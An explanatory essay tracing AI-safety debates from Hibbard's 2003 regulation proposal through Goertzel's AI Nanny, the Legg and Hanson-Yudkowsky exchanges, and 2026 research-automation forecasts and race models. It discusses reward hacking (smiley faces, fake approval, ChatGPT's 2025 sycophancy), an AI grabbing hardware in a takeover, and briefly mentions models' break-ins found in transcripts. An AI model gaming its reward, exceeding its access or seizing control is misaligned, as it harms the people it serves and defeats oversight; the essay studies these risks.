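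This argument is good if builders either understand an AI's values completely or fail completely, but weaker if they can partly steer a system, because its owners may then succeed in making it serve them. Yudkowsky offered no evidence that technical understanding makes people generous.

Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected all of them. One was that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate, with no hard takeoff. Another was that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard denied holding several of the six, but defended inspection by pointing out that people already expect governments to regulate nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky conceded that he might treat the matter as "ordinary politics" if organizations owned influential programs that could not rapidly improve themselves, so much of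 the dispute about government was about takeoff speed.

Goertzel said the same on 23 May, observing that regulation and careful peer review were potentially useful in a soft takeoff. His own forecast was now a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. In his answer three days later, Hibbard set out three policies:

1. Prohibit AI, as Bill Joy had proposed. Hibbard thought this was impossible without stopping technological progress worldwide.
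2. Allow it without regulation, which he said was the position of the institute and most SL4 members. He expected frightened voters to reject this, just as they would reject unregulated nuclear power.
3. Allow it but regulate it, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives.

Hibbard did not want to regulate the AI research being done in 2003. He thought the first intelligent machines were probably decades away, and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them, because a machine would need a lot of experience to use its intelligence well.

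One objection was that rules would slow down law-abiding projects and let outlaws win. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, while a government project could have enormous resources. He could imagine a safe AI project on the scale of the American federal budget, then about $2.3 trillion a year. He had no good answer for countries that refused to regulate, beyond the hope that democracies would stay richer and learn to cooperate. He put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 100% but did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

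### A draft law for AI

Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no previous supporter of regulation had met this challenge. Hibbard admitted he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, but he produced a draft three days later.

Under Hibbard's rule, any machine that learned and could perform at least *N* operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, meaning that it would try different actions and come to prefer those that made people happier. A separate program, trained by experts on human behaviour, would recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that *N* should be 10¹⁵, which he thought was low enough that machines below it could not be much more intelligent than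 humans. Harmless programs that needed more operations per second could apply for exemptions.

He described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. Powerful chips would detect when they were part of a large cluster and stop working without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and supply them only to inspected computing centres. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The milder version also allowed licensed private projects, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they had complied.

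Hibbard's numbers became outdated. He expected chips to level off at about 10¹² operations per second, and his limit for openly sold chips was no higher than that. The PlayStation 5, a games console released in 2020, performs about 10¹³, and by 2022 a leading AI chip could perform roughly 10¹⁵ at the low numerical precision AI needs. His general approach has lasted better. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses a computing threshold, although it counts the total operations used to train a model. People who want a halt to AI development now propose tracking chips.

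The required value was more controversial than the computing limit. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy the rule by drugging everyone into euphoria, or by replacing people with "quintillions" of tiny smiling mannequins. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to do this. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and learns that long-term happiness comes from family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he liked to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

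They also disagreed about who had the right to decide. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, another SL4 member, said that most Americans believed in demons and barely understood simple algebra, so they did not deserve Hibbard's trust. This reminded Hibbard of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who had also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

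Three years later, Hibbard (2006) returned to the subject in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, submitted for a public event. He asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, who would enforce its design. The question exposed a gap in Yudkowsky's policy, because informal pressure cannot stop a careless project that ignores it.

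### Learning values by reinforcement

Hibbard had been defending the use of human happiness to reinforce AI behavior on SL4 since at least December 2002. In a 2006 draft book chapter about AI risk, Yudkowsky used the idea as an example of a fatal mistake. He quoted a 2001 journal article in which Hibbard proposed having machines learn to recognize human happiness, then building the result permanently into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

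Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would recognize people at least as well as people do, so a smiley face would not fool it. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point and repeated an often-told story about an American army program that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could have learned the same thing, and that the result looks foolish only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted.

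He later gave an example, which Hibbard quoted in his reply. Suppose an AI learns from three pictures of human smiles marked as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. When it becomes powerful, it encounters both real smiles and molecular smiley faces. It can easily tell them apart, but nothing in the new pictures determines whether the smiley faces count as good. That depends on the rule it formed from the first fifteen pictures, and its designers may not know that rule.

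Hibbard had changed his design by then. In a 2004 paper he proposed two learning processes that would continue indefinitely. One would learn to recognize people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it, while the other would learn how to make people happy. He argued that people agree almost unanimously on what a human is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He found it inconsistent to imagine a system intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a person from a smiley face. Yudkowsky replied that the new design had the same flaw, because the machine could fill the world with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

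Hibbard was right that a capable machine can learn what people mean, but this does not ensure that it will act on what they mean instead of on whatever produces its reward. His second design has the same problem, since a machine can also fake people's agreement. But Hibbard repeatedly and correctly complained that Yudkowsky had not shown that every form of reinforcement learning must lead to this outcome. Hibbard did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and considered "more likely" about the best anyone could achieve.

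### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had close ties to the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and for a time he held the title of the institute's director of research. When he wrote about his work on his blog in October 2010, many people influenced by the institute commented that they hoped the work would fail. One compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

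Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to them at length. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, and disputed only that this was highly likely. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the claim, so he put one together from four premises he had often heard:

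| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but he was not convinced. Great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with other minds. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed over time and already take many forms, so they seem fairly robust. |
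| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human. Progress to that level should be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless the AGI started with a provably Friendly design. | Unknown. The answer depends on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems. |

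Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. He also doubted that provable safety was possible. A proof would depend on current physics, which scientists might revise, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic computers would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a possibly provable AGI, called GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to build.

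Goertzel proposed that researchers learn about safety by building artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot servants, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. They would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. Goertzel worried more that malicious people would misuse early AGIs than that the machines would get out of control. He also argued that refusing to build AGI had victims, because AGI could cure diseases, and joked that his critics were killing his grandmother.

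Readers debated the post in a LessWrong thread, *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One supported Goertzel's hope about empathy by arguing that a very intelligent machine would lose too much by not cooperating with people. Others asked what people gain by cooperating with bacteria. Another reader raised comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade, because nobody has time to do everything. Defenders of the institute's view answered that this fails if the stronger party can turn the weaker one into something more useful, as a superintelligence might do with a person's atoms.

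Another critic thought Goertzel had misunderstood the second premise. This person wrote that the main difficulty was getting roughly human values into a machine at all, and that most AGI programmers underestimated it. Someone else argued that safety research was urgent even if the chance of a hard takeoff was only about 2%.

That last argument shows how the two sides could argue about different questions. Suppose a hard takeoff has a 10% chance of happening and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The total risk is 5%, so Goertzel is right that extinction isn't "highly likely". But 5% is still enormous, and could justify years of safety work if waiting is less dangerous than going ahead. Goertzel didn't think waiting was less dangerous, because he doubted that people could handle other new technologies without AGI's help and expected AGI development to continue whatever he did.

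Some people tried to combine the two approaches. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post, suggested that the institute concentrate on formal theory while people who built AGIs developed safety mechanisms for them. In a long soft takeoff, early AGIs might even help with the research. In January 2012 the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a published debate with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opened with their shared views that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.

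### The AI Nanny

Goertzel had been thinking for years about how to manage the Singularity. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) includes a section on "Singularity Stewardship". In September 2011 he explained the Nanny, which he had only mentioned the year before. He admitted that the idea irritated him and that he hated anything that restricted his freedom.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) described an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose. It would have to hand over control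 to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then, people would work out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to create it safely.

He argued that people cannot stop technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that human institutions are becoming less able to keep watch. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stayed friendly as it became vastly more intelligent. He wanted the Nanny to halt superintelligence temporarily, not to ban new technology permanently. He chose a machine to enforce the halt because he did not believe governments could.

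The plan's obvious weakness is that any mistake in the Nanny's goals could be impossible to correct, since Goertzel said it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. A year earlier he had written that safety was hard to define precisely and that powerful AGIs would be unpredictable, yet he now expected an AGI to follow programmed goals for two centuries. He answered that the Nanny would not change its intelligence much, and that one of its goals would be to listen when thoughtful people told it that it had misunderstood the others. But he granted that it might misunderstand that goal too, and he wrote only "Oops" about the possibility that somebody would discover a fatal flaw just after the launch.

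According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of a Friendly AI. That seems right for the most important problems, specifying what people want and making a very powerful system keep pursuing it. Goertzel's design avoids only the problem of preserving those goals through unlimited self-improvement. One of his readers also thought the Nanny would come too late, since other groups would be building their own AGIs at the same time.

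In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and his Novamente colleague Joel Pitt considered what developers could do without a Nanny or any guarantee of safety. They recommended teaching AGIs ethics in stages, as people teach children, and keeping the first rounds of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They preferred open development because more people would find mistakes, although they admitted that terrorists could copy the work.

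Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban on AGI was unlikely either before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public that human-level AI was near. Before it, governments would be unable to separate dangerous research from the ordinary AI in search engines and trading systems. After it, the advantages of AGI would be too obvious, and countries that joined a ban would struggle to detect cheating. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted advanced AGI soon, before better infrastructure allowed less ethical developers to build it by "brute force". In 2001, Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for hurrying.

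### How language models arrived

Up to the end of 2026, AI developed more as Finney, Hibbard and Goertzel had expected than as Yudkowsky had. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, holding back the largest version for nine months. It offered GPT-3 to selected developers in 2020 and opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Companies have since released stronger models every few months. Coding assistants were among the first widely used products, as Finney's list of stages would suggest. But models became better than most people at some tasks while still unreliable at much easier ones.

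Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful systems. The leading models run in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and huge numbers of people have personal conversations with them. He was wrong that a machine would need to connect words with sights, sounds and smells before it could reason, since language models learned a great deal of reasoning from text alone.

Companies also use a method close to the one he and Yudkowsky argued about. People compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot is rewarded for answers that score well. This has made chatbots much more helpful, but it has the weakness Yudkowsky described, because a model can learn to win approval without being helpful. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which the company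 blamed partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The episode also supports Goertzel's view, because users noticed the problem within days and OpenAI reversed the change. But learning from deployed systems works only when developers discover mistakes in time and can undo them. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only when it searched old transcripts. METR's reviewers thought today's models are low-risk mainly because their abilities are limited. If they are right, what developers learn from these models may not be enough for much stronger ones.

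Other parts of Goertzel's plan did not happen. He expected the first AGIs to have explicit goals that their designers could inspect, as OpenCog did. He conceded that an AGI might be much harder to control if its builders poorly understood how it worked, as is the case with modern language models. He also wanted humanity to study early AGIs and then decide together what to do, but competing companies have mostly decided for themselves when to build and release the next model.

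Gradual progress so far does not rule out a hard takeoff later. Goertzel expected progress to be gradual until an AGI had clearly matched a highly intelligent human, and he thought a hard takeoff would become likely, if at all, only after that.

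## The 2008 debates on Overcoming Bias

In September 2008 Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias that the AI he had once planned to build would have wiped out humanity, and that he had been wrong to hurry. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, replied that any group waiting for a complete solution to safety would not be first and so would not matter. Later that autumn Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson on how much being first would matter.

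### The plan Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that from 1996 to 2000 he had wanted any superintelligence as fast as possible, by any method that looked as if it might work. He saw no danger in this because he expected a more intelligent mind to be more moral.

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) reconstructs Yudkowsky's argument from 1997. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can't affect any choice and people should act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning, so people should build a superintelligence to find it. By this reasoning, anyone who warned that the machine might kill everybody was claiming either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building the machine could not be wrong.

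The first step of the argument works. If *q* is the chance that life has a meaning, the expected difference in value between two actions is *q* times their difference in a meaningful world, because they don't differ in value in a meaningless one. A later step fails, because a machine might discover what is right and not care, or never try to find out. Yudkowsky wrote that he had assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to compel any mind must be what people mean by "right".

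Eliezer Yudkowsky first saw a threat to human survival in 1997 or 1998, according to *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). When other enthusiasts said that defence against nanotechnology would be easy, some of them citing unbreakable diamond-like walls, he pointed out that diamond can't withstand a nuclear weapon. He then decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so he would hurry as he had already planned, "but now, with a different reason". People are less likely to look for flaws in an argument that supports a plan they already have, though the argument may still be sound.

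By early 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that AI could be dangerous too, and he still wanted to hurry. In a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky called AI "much less risky than nanotechnology" and gave humanity's chance of survival as a product:

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group makes its AI Friendly)

Hurrying raises the chance that AI comes first but may lower the first group's chance of success. For example, if Friendly AI is possible, and hurrying raises the former from 50% to 80% but cuts the latter from 50% to 30%, the chance of survival falls from 25% to 24%. Yudkowsky said in the same message that he thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, so he saw little to lose by going fast. He wanted the Singularity Institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

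### What changed in 2002

Yudkowsky traced his change of mind to an unfinished science fiction story. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes the story's central idea, a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without thinking or evolving. He had been comparing natural selection and human intelligence, two processes that produce complex designs. Adding the fictional effect as a third example showed him that each steers the future into a small part of what is possible. He called any process that does this an optimization process.

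In Yudkowsky's account, an AI has a model that predicts the results of its actions and a utility function, a rule that scores those results. With a different utility function, the same AI would pursue a different future just as effectively, so intelligence alone gives no reason to expect good goals. Yudkowsky later concluded that his own 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

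A commenter called Roko objected that many minds, including human ones, do not maximize a fixed utility function, and that committing to build a superintelligence that did seemed dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed about humans but thought the insight still held. It does, because the old plan fails if even some very intelligent machines could have terrible goals.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the realization to late 2002. Five days before that post, he had admitted he was no longer sure of the order of events, or even the year. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. Another quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organizations work on enhancing human intelligence, starting with at least $100 million a year. He added that people were not paying enough attention for this to happen, and that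 "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

Yudkowsky's reversal was about when a builder should start, not what governments should do. In 2008 he still thought the usual arguments against banning or regulating technology were mostly right, but he now thought many of his earlier hopes for science and private industry were equally mistaken.

### "Others will beat you to it"

AGI researchers often told Yudkowsky that if they delayed development to work on safety, projects that ignored it would overtake them. He had once said similar things. By 2008 he suspected that people found the argument persuasive because they could easily imagine a rival succeeding, while killing six billion people by mistake did not seem real to them. He admitted that it was unsafe to guess what others were thinking, and a bad motive would not make the argument wrong.

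Yudkowsky's better reply was that a design is no less dangerous because rival designs are worse. Even the most careful project can still kill everyone. He compared starting without enough knowledge to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine. Clever reasons for taking the step don't change whether a mine is there. People who don't know how a design could fail also can't estimate how much harm their ignorance might do. He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew the ground was safe.

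Readers debated this in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Carl Shulman wrote that the argument about rivals can be valid, because a better chance of beating someone more reckless can outweigh the harm of cutting some precautions, but that it goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. Another commenter, Yvain, asked at what point going full speed ahead would give better results than doing more safety research.

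Yudkowsky told Yvain that careless rivals did not frighten him much. Generalizing from his own case, he thought that people above a certain level of ability would not rush ahead. He had finished a paper on the design of intelligence less than four months before he changed his mind, and he hoped that anyone capable of building an AGI would soon see the danger and stop. A later commenter, William_Quixote, answered that intelligent people can have different values, citing oil executives who take risks with other people's lives. Institutions can also push their members to continue. Legg's career is evidence against Yudkowsky's hope, since he took the danger seriously and still went on to work on building AGI.

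### Shane Legg's objection

Legg understood Yudkowsky to be recommending that researchers find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky for two reasons. People who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Solving Friendliness would also take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on this order was unlikely to build one first.

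Vladimir Nesov replied that speed was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome. If a group intends to launch only an AGI that it knows to be Friendly, leaving out Friendliness does not speed up its plan. Nesov accepted that thinking about AGI design could teach researchers something about safety, as studying statistics or neuroscience could, but only as a step towards a Friendly design.

Yudkowsky argued that Legg had divided one problem into two. He wrote that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI", because the need for safety rules out large classes of design from the start. He compared the difficulty to a blank wall that stays the same height however little time people have. He thought researchers had to forget their rivals to see the wall.

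Legg replied that this did not answer his point about time. He argued that Yudkowsky's institute was one small group among many around the world, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it did not build AGI first, its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future. Most AI researchers Legg had talked to thought that AGI safety was "nuts", so he expected it to be fairly easy to do better than they would. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wrote that the sensible aim was to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since it would probably determine the outcome.

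Nesov agreed that people should use a design with a real 1% chance of success if the alternative was a 99.9% chance of doom, but he did not believe that last-minute precautions could provide even 1%. He compared them to guessing a 150-bit key when you know 100 of the bits. Learning ten more raises the chance of a correct guess about a thousandfold, from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 10¹², but it remains negligible unless you also find the other 40. Legg answered that if somebody else launches first, Nature also "doesn't care if you're totally committed to FAI [Friendly AI] theory".

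### How much partial safety is worth

Neither side gave numbers for the race, but a hypothetical example illustrates their disagreement. Suppose any rival's AI would kill everyone. If a careful group waits for a full solution, it has a 2% chance of being first, and its AI then has a 90% chance of being safe. If it hurries, it has a 20% chance of being first.

| Chance that the hurried AI is safe | Survival if the group waits | Survival if it hurries |
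|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 1.8% | 6% |

Legg's advice is better if a hurried design has more than a 9% chance of being safe, and Nesov's is better if the chance is lower. If the rivals' AIs had a 5% chance of being safe, this threshold would rise to 13.5%, because the group would gain less by overtaking them.

The example also leaves out a third possibility, which Goertzel raised in the thread. He wrote that if practical researchers made a breakthrough, people who had thought deeply about theory would be in a good position to guide the next steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival who wins the race will adopt the waiting group's solution, which then works 90% of the time. The chance of survival from waiting rises from 1.8% to 10.6%. So Legg was too quick to say that a group had to be first to matter. But a rival can adopt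 the solution only if it is ready in time, which Legg doubted.

Since then, safety has turned out to be a matter of degree for systems of limited ability. Developers have trained language models to behave better without proving anything about them, which supports Legg's view. But Nesov and Yudkowsky were discussing machines powerful enough to kill everyone, and nobody yet knows whether the same methods would give a superintelligence a 30% or a 0.1% chance of being safe.

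### One project or a whole economy

Legg and Yudkowsky both assumed that the first powerful AGI would determine the future. Hanson questioned that assumption in his debate with Yudkowsky, which began in June 2008 and took place mainly in November and December.

Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the best ones to itself until it can "take over the world". The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in roughly this way, though without the aim of taking over the world. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of the funding, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from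 a large community of makers and users.

Hanson also compared three great increases in economic growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. The earliest humans displaced nearly all their competitors. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something by being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it depended on the rest of the economy and did not take over the world. Hanson thought first movers had gained less each time mainly because information had become easier to copy, and expected that trend to continue.

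Hanson predicted rapid change, and Yudkowsky understood him to expect an economy that doubled every month. The two disagreed mostly about where the growth would happen.

Inventions build on one another, but the human brain that produces them stays almost the same. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could redesign itself would also improve the inventor. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9, then 100 improvements lead to 90 more, then 81, and the process stops at a total of 1,000. If *k* is above 1, the process keeps growing until something else limits it.

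Yudkowsky therefore thought a modest change could turn slow progress into an explosion. For example, an AI might suddenly acquire far more hardware by renting it or taking over computers on the internet. Human ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas he thought a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected the biggest jump when an AI understood the theory of AI as well as human researchers did.

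Yudkowsky had two reasons to expect rapid AI progress inside a single project. First, AI programs in 2008 shared very little of what they had learned, because each stored its knowledge in its own form. An AI could apply an improvement to its own code much more easily than sell it to a program with a different design. Second, he doubted that specialized AIs could together do everything people do. An AI that could do biology research like a human would need most of the abilities of a whole mind, so it could learn other jobs too. He compared an AI that could do only one such job to a world economy able to make toasters but not light bulbs.

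If Yudkowsky was right, the outcome depends on how careful the first project is, because nobody else will be able to correct its mistakes. If Hanson was right, the outcome depends on many owners, customers and governments. A project would then lose much less by coming second, which weakens Legg's reason to hurry. Hanson suggested that people who feared domination by one competitor should support whatever keeps competitors close together, such as shared standards and leaks of information.

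Yudkowsky thought people would lose in Hanson's economy too. He expected machines that think far faster than people to find no use for human workers, because explaining a task and checking the answer would take more effort than the answer was worth. Distributed growth would thus prevent one project from taking over, but it would not guarantee a good future for humans. Hanson said in a live debate in 2011 that there was a small chance of a sudden takeover by one project, and that he was glad for Yudkowsky to work on it.

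### What history could settle

Hanson argued that Yudkowsky's theory made the wrong predictions about the past. If changes to the process of invention matter most, the arrival of human culture should have increased growth much more than farming or industry did, but the three increases seem to have been about the same size. Yudkowsky also seemed to credit writing for the rise of farming, when farming more plausibly led to writing. Hanson added that being able to rewrite oneself does not mean being wise enough to do it well. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had read too much into his theory, and answered that farming mattered because it supported many more people, who could then invent things.

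Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson wanted people to test new theories on familiar subjects, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

The historical evidence about AI is ambiguous for a similar reason. Moore's law may describe how chips improve with each calendar year, or with each year of researchers' thinking. Both versions fit the past equally well, because researchers have always thought at human speed. Their predictions differ only when computers do the research. Even in 2013, Yudkowsky's report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quoted Anders Sandberg's complaint about "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion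 could occur".

Yudkowsky named two developments that would count against his view. One, which he thought fairly unlikely, was programmers pushing an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to redesign itself. The other, which he thought should not happen at all, was an AI rising smoothly past the level of a very smart human without understanding its own workings and improving explosively.

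### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI reached its present level mostly by the route Yudkowsky considered less likely. Engineers improved language models with more data, more computing power and better training, and the models did not redesign themselves. He was also too pessimistic about sharing between AI projects. Leading companies use similar designs and can train one model on text that another has written. Bostrom noted that their leads in 2026 were only a few months. But Yudkowsky was right that broad ability would come from single systems, since one language model can write programs, summarize medical papers and translate poetry.

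AI has begun to do AI research, so the part of the theory that history could not test is becoming testable. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

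These figures show that AI does useful research work and is improving quickly, but they don't show how much faster research has become. Suppose a project needs a fixed mix of tasks, and AI does a share *f* of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of the project |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
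| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks researchers chose to hand over, not a share of all research. People also have to check the results, and experiments still take time and computing power. Still, the table shows why forecasts differ so much. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last part of the work, and nobody knows how hard that part will be.

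In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. His median date for full automation was 2040, but he still gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

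The two forecasts differ widely on dates, but a 20% chance within about two years is still a strong reason to prepare. Neither forecast settles whether *k* will exceed 1, because research can become much faster for a while and then slow down as the remaining problems get harder. The share of tasks that agents complete could rise steadily whether or not *k* exceeds 1.

There is even less evidence on whether one project would get far ahead of the others. OpenAI's figures cover gains inside a single company, as in Hanson's UberTool story, but its competitors can automate their research too. If they do so at about the same time, growth could be as fast as Yudkowsky expected without being confined to one project. Small leads would also matter more. If automation made research ten times faster, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress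 at the old speed.

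## Models of a race to build AI

AI researchers often told Yudkowsky that if careful people delayed, someone careless would win. Carl Shulman had defended a version of this argument in the comments on Overcoming Bias, and over the next few years he helped turn it into a mathematical model. In the model, the closer the race is, the less careful the winner can be. Later researchers changed the model's assumptions, and some reached opposite conclusions about secrecy and whether rivals can hold back.

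### From arms control to game theory

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) addressed the familiar objection that competition between countries would defeat any regulation meant to slow AI. Supporters of the Singularity sometimes cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in support, and Shulman examined how AI differs from those weapons.

Shulman developed the comparison together with Stuart Armstrong, then at the company InhibOx. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) imagined a government that is the only one with advanced AI for a few months and uses it to speed up research. Rivals a few months behind could then be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm them safely. Gaps at least that long separated the first tests of the first five nuclear powers, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

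AI could also cause a catastrophe during development, before anyone meant to use it as a weapon. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and found it extremely improbable, so nobody learned whether leaders would have given up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of killing everyone. An AI accident would threaten all of humanity, while the winner of the race would keep most of the benefits, so each competitor has reason to take more risk than the competitors would collectively want. Shulman and Armstrong gave the example of adding computing power, which makes an AI faster but may make it too fast for people to supervise.

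They thought countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to enforce. A bomb requires rare materials and large equipment, but they expected AI to need only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor people and computers throughout every country that signed. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. They hoped that the first country to get ahead could use its early AI to enforce safety rules and then "go slow", much as Goertzel hoped an AI Nanny would.

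They also said the full paper would present a game-theoretic model of the race. They wrote almost entirely about governments, and the first commenter asked whether companies might race too.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

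A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Yudkowsky had reasoned informally in 2001 that a controlled ascent must be quicker when rivals are close behind. The model gives an exact rule for two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can do one of two things:

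- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ.

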